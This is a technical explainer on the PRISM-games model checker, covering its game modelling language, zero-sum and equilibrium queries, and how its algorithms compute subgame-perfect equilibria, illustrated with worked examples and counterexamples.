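module hand2 = hand1 [r1=r2, p1=p2, s1=s2] endmodule

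module recorder                  // no player controls this module
  win : [-1..2] init -1;         // 0: draw, 1 or 2: that player won
  [r1,p2] true -> (win'=2);      // paper beats rock
  [r1,s2] true -> (win'=1);      // rock beats scissors
  [r1,r2] true -> (win'=0);
  // six more commands for the other pairs of actions
endmodule

rewards "score1"                 // player one's score
  [r1,s2] true : 1;
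  [r1,p2] true : -1;
  // four more lines for the other wins and losses
endrewards
```

Each command has an action name in square brackets, then a condition, then an arrow followed by the change to the variables. The players' modules have no variables, and the condition `true` makes all three actions available in every state. The recorder has one command for each of the nine pairs of actions. In these commands, `win'` is the value of `win` after the step. Since no player controls the recorder, it must never have a choice between two commands.

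Earlier versions of the language could not express such a game, for reasons that Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues give in *PRISM-games 3.0*. In ordinary PRISM models, modules move together when their commands have the same action name. In a concurrent game, players need to choose independently between differently named actions, so each action name belongs to only one player. The effect of one player's action must also be able to depend on what another player does, which lists such as `[r1,p2]` make possible. Chance may also affect several players at once.

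The medium access model shows how this works. A channel module, which no player controls, has a variable `c` for collisions:

```
[t1,t2] true -> q2 : (c'=false) + (1-q2) : (c'=true);
```

If both users transmit, the probability of no collision is `q2`. User 1's transmit command contains the update `s1'=c'?0:1`, which sets `s1` to 0 after a collision and to 1 otherwise. User 2's command uses the same `c'`, so a single random draw determines what happens to both messages. With `q2` = 0.75, both get through with probability 0.75 and otherwise neither does. With two separate draws, both would get through with probability of only about 0.56, and often only one would.

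For turn-based games, the file starts with `smg` instead of `csg`, and players control states rather than modules. PRISM's *Modelling Language* explains that the file lists the actions and modules that belong to each player, and a player controls the states whose transitions all come from that player's list. If a state has transitions from two players' lists, the tool reports an error. The keyword `tptg` is for turn-based games with real-valued clocks, which the tool translates into ordinary turn-based games.

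### From the text to a table of states

As in PRALINE, a state is one combination of values for all the variables. PRISM-games starts from the initial state, works out the result of every available joint action, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The rock-paper-scissors model has four states, one for each value of `win`. Each state has nine joint actions, of which three lead to a draw, three to a win for player one and three to a win for player two. The complete table therefore has 36 entries, all with probability 1.

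PRISM's website extends the model with a counter that runs from 0 to *k* + 1, where *k* is the number of rounds to analyse. For *k* = 10, the counter and `win` have 48 combinations of values, but only 34 can occur because `win` is −1 exactly when the counter is 0.

In the slides *PRISM-games*, Parker (2024), one of the tool's developers, gives the example of two robots that cross a corridor of three cells in opposite directions. The game has nine states, one for each pair of positions. Three of them are labelled "crash" because both robots are in the same cell. Two robots on a 10 × 10 grid have 10,000 pairs of positions, and a third robot would raise this to a million combinations while adding only a few lines to the model's text.

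PRISM-games stores concurrent games explicitly, with a separate entry for each possible transition. For turn-based games, it also has a symbolic engine that uses decision diagrams to exploit regularities in the model. Parker reports big gains from this engine on some models.

### Zero-sum queries and equilibrium queries

PRISM-games expresses properties in rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards). This logic takes the operators P, for probabilities, and R, for expected rewards, from existing logics and adds coalitions, written in double angle brackets. A property with a threshold is either true or false in a state. If `=?` replaces the threshold, the tool computes the probability or expected reward.

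A zero-sum query concerns what one coalition can guarantee whatever the other players do. The formula `<<C>> P>=0.9 [F goal]` is true if coalition C has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 against every strategy of the others. The computation treats the others as opponents even if they have no reason to interfere. In rock-paper-scissors, `<<one>> Pmax=? [win!=2 U win=1]` is the highest probability that player one can guarantee of being the first to win a round, which is 1/2. This is also the lowest probability to which player two can limit player one, because these two values are equal for every zero-sum objective in the logic.

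An equilibrium query names two coalitions, separated by a colon, and gives each an objective. The coalitions must together include all the players. With `max=?`, each coalition tries to maximise its own objective, and the tool computes the values of a welfare-optimal equilibrium.

The medium access game shows how much the two kinds of query can differ. Suppose simultaneous transmissions always fail, each user has energy for one attempt, and there are two time slots.

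- `<<p1>> Pmax=? [F<=2 sent1]` has the value 1/2. User 2 might try to transmit in the same slot as user 1, and user 1's best protection is to choose a slot at random.
- `<<p1:p2>> max=? (P[F<=2 sent1] + P[F<=2 sent2])` has the value 2. One user transmits in each slot, both messages arrive, and neither user could do better.

When an equilibrium query includes a threshold, PRISM-games compares the threshold only with the optimal total. The query is therefore different from EVE's E-Nash question of whether a property holds in some equilibrium. In the stag hunt, "the total is at most 6" would be false because the welfare-optimal total is 15, although two of the three equilibria have a total of exactly 6.

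The keyword `min` specifies a cost-optimal equilibrium, not the worst equilibrium under `max`. In one example in PRISM's *Property Specification*, the comment describes players who want to minimise their costs, but the formula mistakenly contains `max=?`, which specifies an equilibrium between players who try to maximise them.

### The robot formulas in plain English

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the logic with two robots on a grid, each heading for its own goal cell. The formulas below use slightly simplified notation. The reward structure "steps" gives 1 for every step.

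| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `<<rbt1>> Pmax=? [!crash U<=10 goal1]` | The highest probability with which robot 1 can guarantee to reach its goal within 10 steps and without a crash, whatever robot 2 does |
| `<<rbt1:rbt2>> max>=2 (P[F goal1] + P[!crash U<=10 goal2])` | There is a welfare-optimal equilibrium in which both robots are certain to reach their goals, and robot 2 does so within 10 steps and without a crash beforehand |
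| `<<rbt1:rbt2>> min=? (R{steps}[F goal1] + R{steps}[F goal2])` | The smallest total of expected steps in any equilibrium between robots that each want to arrive as soon as possible |

The threshold of 2 in the middle row means certainty for both robots because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Formulas can also be nested. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example in which the two robots, acting as one coalition, can reach with probability at least 0.75 a state from which the cost-optimal total is at most 5 steps. The tool first finds the states that satisfy the inner equilibrium formula and then treats them as the target of the outer one.

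### Objectives that the tool supports

Equilibrium queries for concurrent games allow the following objectives.

| Objective | Notation | What the player's value is |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | `P[X a]` | Probability that `a` holds after one step |
| Bounded reachability | `P[F<=k a]` or `P[b U<=k a]` | Probability of reaching `a` within *k* steps, in the second form with `b` true until then |
| Unbounded reachability | `P[F a]` or `P[b U a]` | The same without a step limit |
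| Instantaneous reward | `R[I=k]` | Expected reward of the state after exactly *k* steps |
| Cumulative reward | `R[C<=k]` | Expected total reward over the first *k* steps |
| Reward until a goal | `R[F a]` | Expected total reward before reaching `a`, where a run that never reaches it counts as infinite |

The two objectives in a query must both be probabilities or both be rewards, but one can have a step limit and the other not. A query can also express a robot's goal of avoiding a hazard forever, because maximising the probability of staying safe is the same as minimising the probability of ever reaching the hazard. The query then uses `min` for both players.

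PRISM-games' equilibrium queries support fewer temporal goals than EVE. For example, they cannot express the goal of the peers in the file-sharing game, to download infinitely often, which combines two temporal operators ("always eventually"). PRISM-games supports a wider range of objectives for turn-based games, including long-run averages and several objectives for one coalition, but only in zero-sum queries.

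### What the tool returns

A query returns either true or false, or numerical values. The tool can also construct the strategies and write them to a file in dot, a text format for drawing graphs. Each node is a state, and each edge shows the probabilities with which the players choose their actions in that state. For a zero-sum query, the graph contains the coalition's strategy and every possible response by the other players. In rock-paper-scissors, it shows the player choosing each action with probability 1/3 until somebody has won.

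In PRISM's example of an equilibrium query, two users each have enough energy for two transmissions and want to get two messages through. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.9 if the other user waits and 0.75 if both transmit at once. In the equilibrium, user 2 transmits while user 1 waits, and user 1 takes over once user 2 has either succeeded twice or can no longer do so. Each user's equilibrium value is therefore the probability of two successes in a row, 0.9² = 0.81. If they always transmitted at the same time, that probability would be only about 0.56.

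The memory a strategy needs depends on the query. Without a step limit, a zero-sum strategy needs only one distribution per state. With a limit, it needs one for every state and time step, since a robot with two steps left may have to take a risk that it would avoid with ten. Equilibrium strategies need one more bit, which records whether one player's objective is settled. Once it is settled, both players work towards the other objective, and the graph marks these edges with "MDP" instead of "CSG".

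PRISM's *Instructions* describe how to inspect a strategy step by step in the graphical interface's simulator. Users can also fix a strategy and check other properties of the resulting game. For example, after computing one robot's fastest route, a user could check how likely a crash is if the other robot tries to cause one.

### Versions

PRISM-games is free software under the GNU General Public License and runs on all major operating systems. It was first released in February 2012. Version 3.0, from May 2020, introduced concurrent stochastic games and equilibrium queries. Version 3.2, from November 2023, added the symbolic engine for turn-based games and support for correlated and fair equilibria in equilibrium queries.

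The most recent PRISM-games release in PRISM's news list is 3.2.2, from January 2026, which supports the Unified Markov Binary format for storing models. The PRISM-games download page still lists 3.2.1, from January 2024, as the current version. PRISM itself is numbered separately, and version 4.11 came out on 9 October 2026. Its new features, such as exporting a strategy together with the resulting model, are not automatically part of PRISM-games.

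## How PRISM-games computes an equilibrium for two coalitions

To answer an equilibrium query, PRISM-games solves a series of payoff tables, one for each state at each step, and uses the equilibrium values of one table as payoffs in the next. It solves each table with the SMT method for bimatrix games. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the algorithm in their 2020 paper.

### Merging players into coalitions

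A bimatrix game has only two players, so the algorithm first turns each coalition into one player. The states and transition probabilities stay the same. A coalition's action is a list of one action per member, using the idle action for members who have no choice in that state. A coalition of two users who can each transmit or wait has four actions, and a coalition of ten has 1,024.

The 2020 paper extends the medium access game to three users. A message gets through with probability 0.95 if one user transmits, 0.75 if two do and 0.5 if all three do. User 1 plays against a coalition of users 2 and 3. Suppose one slot is left and each side wants to maximise its expected number of delivered messages. The coalition can send exactly one message in two ways, which share a column here because they have the same payoffs.

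| | Neither member transmits | One member transmits | Both members transmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 waits | 0, 0 | 0, 0.95 | 0, 1.5 |
| User 1 transmits | 0.95, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 1 |

User 1 does better by transmitting no matter what the coalition does, and the coalition's best response is for both members to transmit. The equilibrium values are 0.5 and 1.

Merging players can change the result. If three simultaneous messages each got through with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, the coalition would keep one member silent, because 0.75 is more than 2 × 0.3. If the silent member decided alone, they would transmit, since a probability of 0.3 is better than none. An equilibrium between coalitions guarantees that no coalition gains by changing its joint plan, but a single member with their own aims might still gain by deviating alone.

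A coalition's mixed strategy is a distribution over joint actions, so its members may also need a shared source of randomness. For example, if users 2 and 3 toss a coin to decide which one of them transmits, both must see the result.

### Working backwards from a deadline

If both objectives have a step limit, the algorithm uses backward induction. If both limits are $k$ steps, for example, it starts at step $k$ and works backwards to the present.

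1. With no steps left, it gives every state its final values. For the probability of reaching a target, the value is 1 in target states and 0 elsewhere. For a cumulative reward it is 0, and for the reward at exactly step $k$ it is the reward of the state.
2. With one step left, it builds a payoff table for each state. The rows are the actions of coalition 1 and the columns those of coalition 2.
3. It finds a welfare-optimal equilibrium of each table and stores the two values and the two strategies.
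4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with two steps left, then three, and so on up to $k$.

Let $v^{\ell}_{n}(s)$ be the stored value of coalition $\ell$ in state $s$ with $n$ steps left. If coalition 1 chooses action $a_i$ and coalition 2 chooses $b_j$, the table entry of coalition $\ell$ for a cumulative reward is

$$z^{\ell}_{ij}=r^{\ell}_S(s)+r^{\ell}_A\bigl(s,(a_i,b_j)\bigr)+\sum_{s'}\delta\bigl(s,(a_i,b_j)\bigr)(s')\cdot v^{\ell}_{n-1}(s')$$

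The first two terms are the immediate rewards for the state and for the joint action. The sum is the expected value of the next state. For probabilities and for the reward at exactly step $k$, only the sum remains.

The stored strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In each table, neither coalition can gain by changing its action now if both follow the stored strategies afterwards. Since this holds in every state and at every step, neither can gain by deviating for several steps either. Choosing the best equilibrium in every table does not always give the best equilibrium of the whole game, because the threat of a worse continuation can make the coalitions cooperate earlier.

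### The medium access game by hand

In one version of the two-user medium access game, each user has enough energy for one transmission. A lone transmission always succeeds. If both users transmit at once, both transmissions succeed with probability $q$ (between 0 and 1) and otherwise both fail. Each user wants to maximise the probability that their message gets through before the deadline.

With one slot left, the table for the starting state is:

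| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | q, q | 1, 0 |
| User 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both users transmit, the next state has values (1, 1) with probability $q$ and (0, 0) with probability $1-q$, so their expected values are $(q,q)$. Transmitting is better for each user whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has both transmitting, and the algorithm stores $(q,q)$. If $q$ is below 1/2, their total of $2q$ is less than the 1 they would get if only one transmitted. But that is not an equilibrium, because the silent user would get 0 and could get $q$ by transmitting.

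With two slots left, a user who waits while the other transmits can use the last slot alone. If both wait, they are in the starting state with one slot left, where the stored values are $(q,q)$.

| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | q, q | 1, 1 |
| User 1 waits | 1, 1 | q, q |

This table has three equilibria. In two of them, one user transmits and the other waits, for a total of 2. In the third, each user transmits with probability 1/2 and expects $(1+q)/2$, for a total of $1+q$. Since $q$ is less than 1, taking turns gives the higher total, and the algorithm stores (1, 1). Both orders give the same values, so the choice of who goes first is arbitrary.

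Suppose it picks the profile in which user 1 goes first. If user 1 waits instead, the strategies stored for one remaining slot apply, and both users transmit. User 1 then succeeds with probability $q$ rather than 1. Transmitting is in user 2's interest at that point, so user 2's threat to transmit is credible.

With three slots left, the entry for both waiting rises to (1, 1) because two slots are enough to take turns. Only a simultaneous transmission does harm. Any profile in which at least one user is certain to wait is an equilibrium with a total of 2, so there are infinitely many equilibria. The stored strategies may have both users wait in the first slot, which does not reduce their payoffs.

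### When one side's outcome is settled

Once user 1's message has got through, nothing later can change user 1's value, so PRISM-games stops building tables. It treats the two coalitions as a single decision maker who wants the best result for user 2, which turns the rest of the game into a Markov decision process. Solving this with standard probabilistic model checking is much easier than solving a bimatrix game in every state.

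Kwiatkowska and colleagues justify this switch by noting that the coalition whose value can no longer change is indifferent between all its actions, and that the other coalition cannot do better than it would with full cooperation. A profile that gives the other coalition this maximum value is therefore an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has a larger total.

Other equilibria can be worse. Suppose each user has energy for two transmissions but only one message to send. After succeeding, user 1 could transmit again just to disturb user 2. User 1 loses nothing by doing this, so it can be part of an equilibrium. In the welfare-optimal equilibrium, user 1 stays silent, so the computed values assume that a player with nothing left to gain will help the other. A modeller who doubts this could give the player a reason to act otherwise, such as a penalty for each further slot spent waiting.

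The point at which an objective is settled depends on its type.

| Objective | Settled when |
|---|---|
| Probability of reaching a target | The play reaches the target, breaks a condition that must hold until then, or runs out of steps |
| Reward until a goal | The play reaches the goal |
| Reward at step *k*, or over *k* steps | No steps are left |

If both coalitions collect rewards over the same number of steps, their objectives end together and the switch never happens.

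The switch also takes care of two different deadlines. Suppose user 1 has only one slot to get a message through but user 2 has two. After the first slot, user 1's outcome is settled, and the rest is a Markov decision process for user 2. If both users wait in the first slot, the values are therefore (0, 1), since user 2 can then transmit alone. The table for the first slot is:

| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
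|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | q, q | 1, 1 |
| User 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

User 1 always does better by transmitting, and user 2's best response is to wait. Because the deadlines differ, there is only one equilibrium, in which user 1 goes first.

Equilibrium strategies need their extra bit of memory because the state alone may not show whether the switch has happened. For example, a robot may reach its goal cell and then move on. Both robots can later return to their positions from before the visit, but now the first robot should make way for the second instead of pursuing its own route. In the medium access game, the state records which messages have got through, so the extra bit adds no information.

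PRISM-games combines both parts into a complete strategy. Players follow the stored equilibrium strategies, which may be randomised, until one objective is settled, and then follow the strategy for the Markov decision process, which needs no randomisation.

### Value iteration without a deadline

If neither objective has a step limit, there is no last step to start from, so PRISM-games uses value iteration. It starts with the values (0, 0) in every state where neither objective is settled and repeats the same table-solving step. After each round, it compares the sum of the two values in each state with the sum from the round before. It stops when the largest relative change is small enough, though this does not bound the remaining error.

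For objectives without a limit, the algorithm requires that each one is eventually settled with probability 1, whatever the players do. The plain medium access game fails this condition because both users can wait forever. We therefore assume that the channel breaks down for good with probability 0.1 after each slot, that each user wants to get a message through before this happens, and that $q = 0.5$.

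If user 1 transmits alone, the channel survives with probability 0.9 and user 2 can then transmit. The values are (1, 0.9), and the algorithm knows them from the first round because it has already solved the Markov decision process for user 2. In the first round, the table is:

| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.9 |
| User 1 waits | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

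There are two welfare-optimal equilibria, with values (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), each with a total of 1.9. If the algorithm stores (1, 0.9), the entry for both waiting becomes (0.9, 0.81) in the second round. The same two equilibria are still welfare-optimal and the total is unchanged, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm tracks the sum because a game can have several welfare-optimal equilibria with different pairs of values, but they all have the same total. In this example, a program that chose arbitrarily between the two equilibria could get (1, 0.9) in one round and (0.9, 1) in the next. Each value would then differ by 0.1 between rounds, although nothing relevant had changed. In their earlier paper on equilibria, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that in all but one of their case studies, the two players could swap values to give another welfare-optimal equilibrium.

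PRISM-games breaks ties in favour of the first coalition, so here it returns (1, 0.9). The order in which the user names the coalitions can therefore affect which coalition gets the higher value. The earlier paper describes a slightly different rule, which selects a welfare-optimal equilibrium with equal values for both players if one exists.

The sum of the two players' values can settle while the individual values keep changing. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example with two states. In state A, player 1 can stop the game or pass to state B. In state B, player 2 can stop the game or pass back to state A. If player 1 stops, player 1 reaches their target with probability 1/4 and player 2 reaches theirs with probability 3/4. If player 2 stops, the probabilities are swapped, so each player wants the other to stop.

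In the first round, passing is worth nothing, so each player would stop and state A has the values (1/4, 3/4). In the second round, player 1 passes because player 2 would stop in state B, and the values of state A become (3/4, 1/4). Player 2 also passes in the second round, so in the third round player 1 gains nothing by passing and the values of state A return to (1/4, 3/4). The values keep alternating between these two pairs, while their sum stays at 1. The players could pass forever, so this game fails the condition that every objective is eventually settled.

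In the plain medium access game without a deadline, both users transmit immediately if each wants to be among the first to get through, and value iteration reaches this result in two rounds. If user 1 transmits alone, the values are (1, 0), so the first table is the same as the one-slot table. In the second round, the entry for both waiting rises to $(q,q)$, but each user still does better by transmitting, and the total stays at $2q$.

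### A deadline for one side only

A query can also combine an objective that has a step limit with one that does not. For example, user 1 might have to get a message through within three slots while user 2 has no deadline. PRISM-games then adds a step counter to the state, which turns the limited objective into an unlimited one on a larger game.

For a limit of $k$ steps, each new state is a pair $(s,n)$, where $n$ counts from 0 to $k+1$ and then stays there. User 1's target label applies only while $n$ is at most $k$. Reaching a labelled state at any time in the new game therefore means reaching the target within $k$ steps in the old one. The plain medium access game has five states, so with a limit of three slots the new game has at most 25.

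Rewards need slightly different counters. For a reward over $k$ steps, the new game gives the reward only while the counter is below $k$, and the player's goal is to reach $k$. For the reward at exactly step $k$, the counter has to go to $k+1$, because a reward until a goal does not include the reward of the goal state.

Value iteration then works on the larger game as before. In the medium access example, user 1's objective is settled by the time the counter passes the limit, so every state from there on belongs to a Markov decision process. Since the counter only goes up, the values stop changing after at most $k+1$ rounds. In effect, the algorithm solves user 2's unlimited problem first and then works backwards from user 1's deadline.

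### Costs instead of payoffs

If the players want to minimise their objectives, PRISM-games solves each table by negation, as for a one-shot game, and computes the smallest value in the Markov decision processes instead of the largest.

Suppose two users have plenty of energy and each pays 1 for every slot that begins with their message undelivered. They want to minimise their expected costs over two slots. With one slot left, a user whose message is still waiting pays 1 whatever happens. With two slots left, the formula for table entries gives these costs:

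| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 2 − q, 2 − q | 1, 2 |
| User 1 waits | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both transmit, each incurs a cost of 1 now and 1 more with probability $1-q$. After the costs are negated, transmitting gives each user the higher payoff whatever the other does, so both transmit in the cost-optimal equilibrium, at a total cost of $4-2q$. Taking turns would have a total cost of 3, which is lower if $q$ is below 1/2, but the user who waits could reduce their own cost from 2 to $2-q$ by transmitting.

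### The zero-sum case

PRISM-games could solve concurrent games for zero-sum queries before it could compute equilibria. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, used the same scheme of merging the players and solving one table per state and step. The tables are simpler because a single number per cell is enough. Coalition 1 wants it to be as large as possible and coalition 2 as small as possible. If $z_{ij}$ are the entries and $x_i$ is the probability that coalition 1 plays row $i$, one linear program solves the table:

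$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i z_{ij}\ge v\ \text{ for every column } j,\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad x_i\ge 0$$

The solution gives the value $v$ and an optimal strategy for coalition 1. All optimal strategies have the same value, so the program need not list them or choose between them, and the algorithm can compare the values between rounds.

In the medium access game, suppose user 1 wants to get a message through and user 2 only wants to prevent this. With one slot left, both users transmit and the value is $q$. With two slots left, the table has $q$ in the cells where both users make the same choice and 1 in the other two. The linear program gives $x=1/2$ and a value of $(1+q)/2$.

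The pattern continues for longer deadlines. With $k$ slots left, user 1 should transmit with probability $1/k$, which amounts to choosing a slot at random, and the value is

$$1-\frac{1-q}{k}$$

In turn-based games, by contrast, zero-sum queries of this kind never need randomised strategies.

The value approaches 1 slowly as $k$ grows. Kwiatkowska and colleagues shorten such computations for unlimited objectives by first finding the states whose value is exactly 0 or 1 with graph algorithms. For the expected reward until a goal, they run value iteration twice. A run that never reaches the goal counts as having infinite reward, but a player minimising the reward could seem to do well by staying in a loop of zero-reward states. The first pass replaces every zero reward with a small positive number, so that reward accumulates in such loops, and gives upper bounds on the values. The second pass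 starts from these bounds and uses the original rewards.

### Complexity

The 2020 paper cites two complexity results for two-player games. Computing the value of a zero-sum concurrent stochastic game is in PSPACE, and finding subgame-perfect equilibria for reachability objectives is PSPACE-complete. The second result comes from Brihaye and colleagues, who studied turn-based games without chance, so it is at best a rough guide to the games that PRISM-games solves. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' earlier paper on equilibria instead cited an exponential-time result for Nash equilibria with reachability objectives.

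PRISM-games does not use the algorithms behind these results. Its running time depends on the number of rounds, the number of states and the time per table. With a step limit of $k$, there are $k$ rounds, so a game with 10,000 states and a limit of 20 steps requires up to 200,000 tables. Without a limit, the number of rounds depends on the stopping criterion. For zero-sum games, even a rough approximation can take exponentially many rounds. The running time also grows linearly with the length of the formula, because the tool evaluates each nested query separately.

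Zero-sum and equilibrium queries differ most in the time they take per table. For a zero-sum query, PRISM-games solves one linear program per table with the simplex method, which is fast on typical inputs. For an equilibrium query, it must find all the equilibria of every table. This search takes much longer for large coalitions, because the number of joint actions is exponential in the number of members.

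## What the computed equilibrium guarantees

If both objectives in an equilibrium query have a step limit, the strategies that PRISM-games returns form an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium between the two coalitions, apart from rounding errors. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that solvers for bimatrix games can be sensitive to such errors. Without a limit, the program stops after finitely many rounds, so any guarantee about its result has to come from a theorem.

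### The correctness theorem

A profile $\sigma$ is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium if, for every coalition $i$ and every state $s$,

$$\mathbb E_s^{\sigma}(X_i)\ \ge\ \sup_{\sigma_i'}\ \mathbb E_s^{\sigma_{-i}[\sigma_i']}(X_i)-\varepsilon$$

The left side is the expected value of coalition $i$'s objective $X_i$ if everybody follows $\sigma$ from $s$. The supremum on the right is the most the coalition can get by switching to another strategy $\sigma_i'$ while the other coalition keeps its own.

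Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2020) state that for every ε > 0 there is a number $N$ such that, after $N$ or more rounds of value iteration, the strategies form a welfare-optimal subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium. The proof compares the game with a shortened version that ends after $n$ steps. Running $n$ rounds of value iteration is backward induction on the shortened game, so no player can gain by deviating in it. If the outcome is almost certain to be settled within $n$ steps, ending the game there changes the values of both following the strategies and deviating from them by at most ε/2 each. A player who deviates in the full game therefore gains at most ε.

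In the medium access game where the channel breaks down with probability 0.1 after each slot, the probability that the channel still works after 51 slots is 0.9⁵¹, which is less than 0.005. Ending the game after 51 slots therefore changes each user's probability of success by less than 0.005.

### Why the theorem needs ε

An exact equilibrium may not exist over an unlimited horizon. One example is the zero-sum medium access game from the previous section, in which user 2 only wants to stop user 1's message, changed to have no deadline and a success probability of $q<1$ for simultaneous transmissions. If user 1 transmits with a small probability $p$ in every slot, user 2 can make the message fail with probability at most $p(1-q)$. User 1 can therefore get as close to certain success as desired by choosing $p$ small enough.

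In an exact equilibrium, user 1 would have to succeed with certainty, because otherwise a more patient strategy would do better. But user 2 could then transmit in a slot in which user 1 transmits with positive probability, so there is no exact equilibrium. With $q=0.5$ and $p=0.02$, however, there is a 0.01-equilibrium in which user 2 transmits immediately.

The theorem does not cover this game. In the games it covers, distant steps hardly affect the payoffs, and exact equilibria exist. In those games, ε only measures the error from stopping early.

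### The condition that every game must settle

The theorem depends on the condition from the previous section that every objective is eventually settled with probability 1, whatever the players do. For a reward accumulated until a goal, this means that the game always reaches the goal. For the probability that `b` holds until `a`, the game must always reach a state where `a` is true or `b` is false. Read literally, this condition would make an objective like `P[F a]` pointless, because `a` would be certain. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a more useful explanation, that continuing no longer changes the outcome. Standard graph algorithms can check the condition. The group had to modify some models from its earlier work that did not meet it.

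An example from the paper's appendix shows what can go wrong otherwise. In state A, player 1 can stop the game, with rewards (1/3, 1), or pass to state B. In state B, player 2 can stop, with rewards (2, 1/3), or pass back to A. Value iteration gives:

| Round | Values in state A | Values in state B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1 | 2, 1/3 |
| 2 | 2, 1/3 | 1/3, 1 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1 | 2, 1/3 |
| 4 | 2, 1/3 | 1/3, 1 |

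A player gains from passing only when the other would stop next, so the values alternate, as they did in the previous section's game with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. Here the total alternates too, between 4/3 and 7/3, so the program never terminates. It also never finds the true optimum, which is for the players to pass forever, because the logic assigns infinite reward to a run that never reaches the goal.

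Ignoring the condition is more dangerous in the game with probabilities. The total never changes in this game, so a program that ignored the condition would stop after the second round, with strategies that make both players pass in their own state. If the players follow these strategies, the game goes on forever and neither reaches a target, so the program would report a total of 1 when the true total is 0.

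### A game that settles and still oscillates

The condition is not always enough. Change the game with probabilities so that each pass carries a 0.1 chance of ending the game with nobody reaching a target. The game now ends with probability 1, whatever the players do. For state A, the published algorithm gives:

- **Round 1:** player 1 stops, and the values are (0.25, 0.75).
- **Round 2:** player 2 would stop in state B, so passing is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 to player 1. The values become (0.675, 0.225).
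- **Round 3:** player 2 would now pass in state B, so passing is worth only 0.9 × 0.225, about 0.20. Player 1 stops again, and the values return to (0.25, 0.75).

The same happens in state B with the players' roles reversed, and the values alternate forever. Only one player moves in each state, and that player always has a strict preference, so the tie-breaking rule never applies.

This contradicts the claim of Kwiatkowska and colleagues that value iteration converges whenever the condition holds. They argue that because the shortened games converge to the full game, the equilibrium values of the shortened games must converge too. But adding one step to a game can change its equilibrium completely. After an even number of rounds, the computed strategies have both players pass, although player 1 could gain 0.25 by stopping in state A. After an odd number, both stop, and player 1 could gain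 0.425 by passing. The computed strategies therefore never become an ε-equilibrium for a small ε, however many rounds the program runs.

The game does have an equilibrium, in which player 1 always stops and player 2 always passes. The theorem's argument also works for strategies that store the choices of every round and replay them from the last round to the first. But for unbounded objectives, the published method keeps only the choices from the last round. The theorem holds for games in which those choices eventually stop changing.

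### Stopping early and measuring ε

Even when the values converge, the stopping rule does not show how close they are to their limit. Suppose both players share a target, which the game reaches with probability 0.001 at each step whatever they do. Each player's true value is 1. If the program stops when the total changes by less than 0.1 percent from one round to the next, it stops after about 690 rounds and reports 0.5. A stricter threshold would help here, but the program could still stop too early if the event were rarer.

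The individual values can also be wrong when the total is right. In another variant of the oscillating game, the 0.1 chance after each pass leads to a fair coin toss that decides which player reaches their target. The total is 1 in every round, so the program stops after round 2 and reports (0.725, 0.275) for state A. At that point its strategies have both players passing until the coin toss, which gives each 0.5. These strategies are an equilibrium, but each reported value is off by 0.225.

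For zero-sum queries about probabilities, the computed values never fall from one round to the next, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Equilibrium values can rise and fall, so a user who stops early can't tell whether the result is too high or too low. Some methods for Markov decision processes and turn-based games compute a lower and an upper bound together, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues suggest extending them to concurrent games.

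They also calculated ε for the strategies from all their case studies without a limit, and it was 0 every time. The calculation fixes one coalition's strategy, which leaves a Markov decision process for the other, and compares the best value in that process with the value of the computed strategy. This is a good test because it does not depend on how the program found the strategies, and it would reveal a gain of at least 0.25 in the oscillating game. The results are evidence only about those models, so anyone with a new model has to repeat the test.

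### The best equilibrium in each state and the best overall

A small ε does not imply that the total is the largest possible. Kwiatkowska and colleagues support the welfare-optimality part of the theorem in one sentence, noting that value iteration selects a welfare-optimal equilibrium in every table. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020), which extends the method to more than two coalitions, uses the same argument.

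The argument leaves out the effect of the threats mentioned in the previous section. A two-stage game shows how much they can matter. Stage 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. In stage 2, both players get 3 if they both choose "high", 1 if they both choose "low", and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing "high" and both choosing "low" are equilibria of stage 2. The table shows the total payoffs over the two stages, first if the players always choose "high" in stage 2, and then if they choose "high" only when both cooperated in stage 1 and "low" otherwise.

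| Stage 1 choices | Stage 1 alone | Always "high" | "High" only after both cooperated, otherwise "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 4, 0 | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

The algorithm starts with stage 2 and stores (3, 3). Adding 3 to every stage 1 payoff still leaves defecting better whatever the other player does, so the algorithm reports a total of 8. If the players threaten to choose "low" after a defection, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 6, so cooperation is an equilibrium with a total of 12. It is also subgame-perfect, since "low" is an equilibrium of stage 2. Adding the history to the state would not help, because the algorithm would still choose "high" after every history. The economists Benoit and Krishna studied such threats in their 1985 work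 on finitely repeated games.

The lower total is defensible if the players can talk before stage 2. Choosing "low" hurts both of them, so after a defection they would both gain by agreeing on "high", and the threat of "low" is not very convincing. But if a designer installs fixed strategies on two devices, nobody renegotiates, and the designer would want the total of 12.

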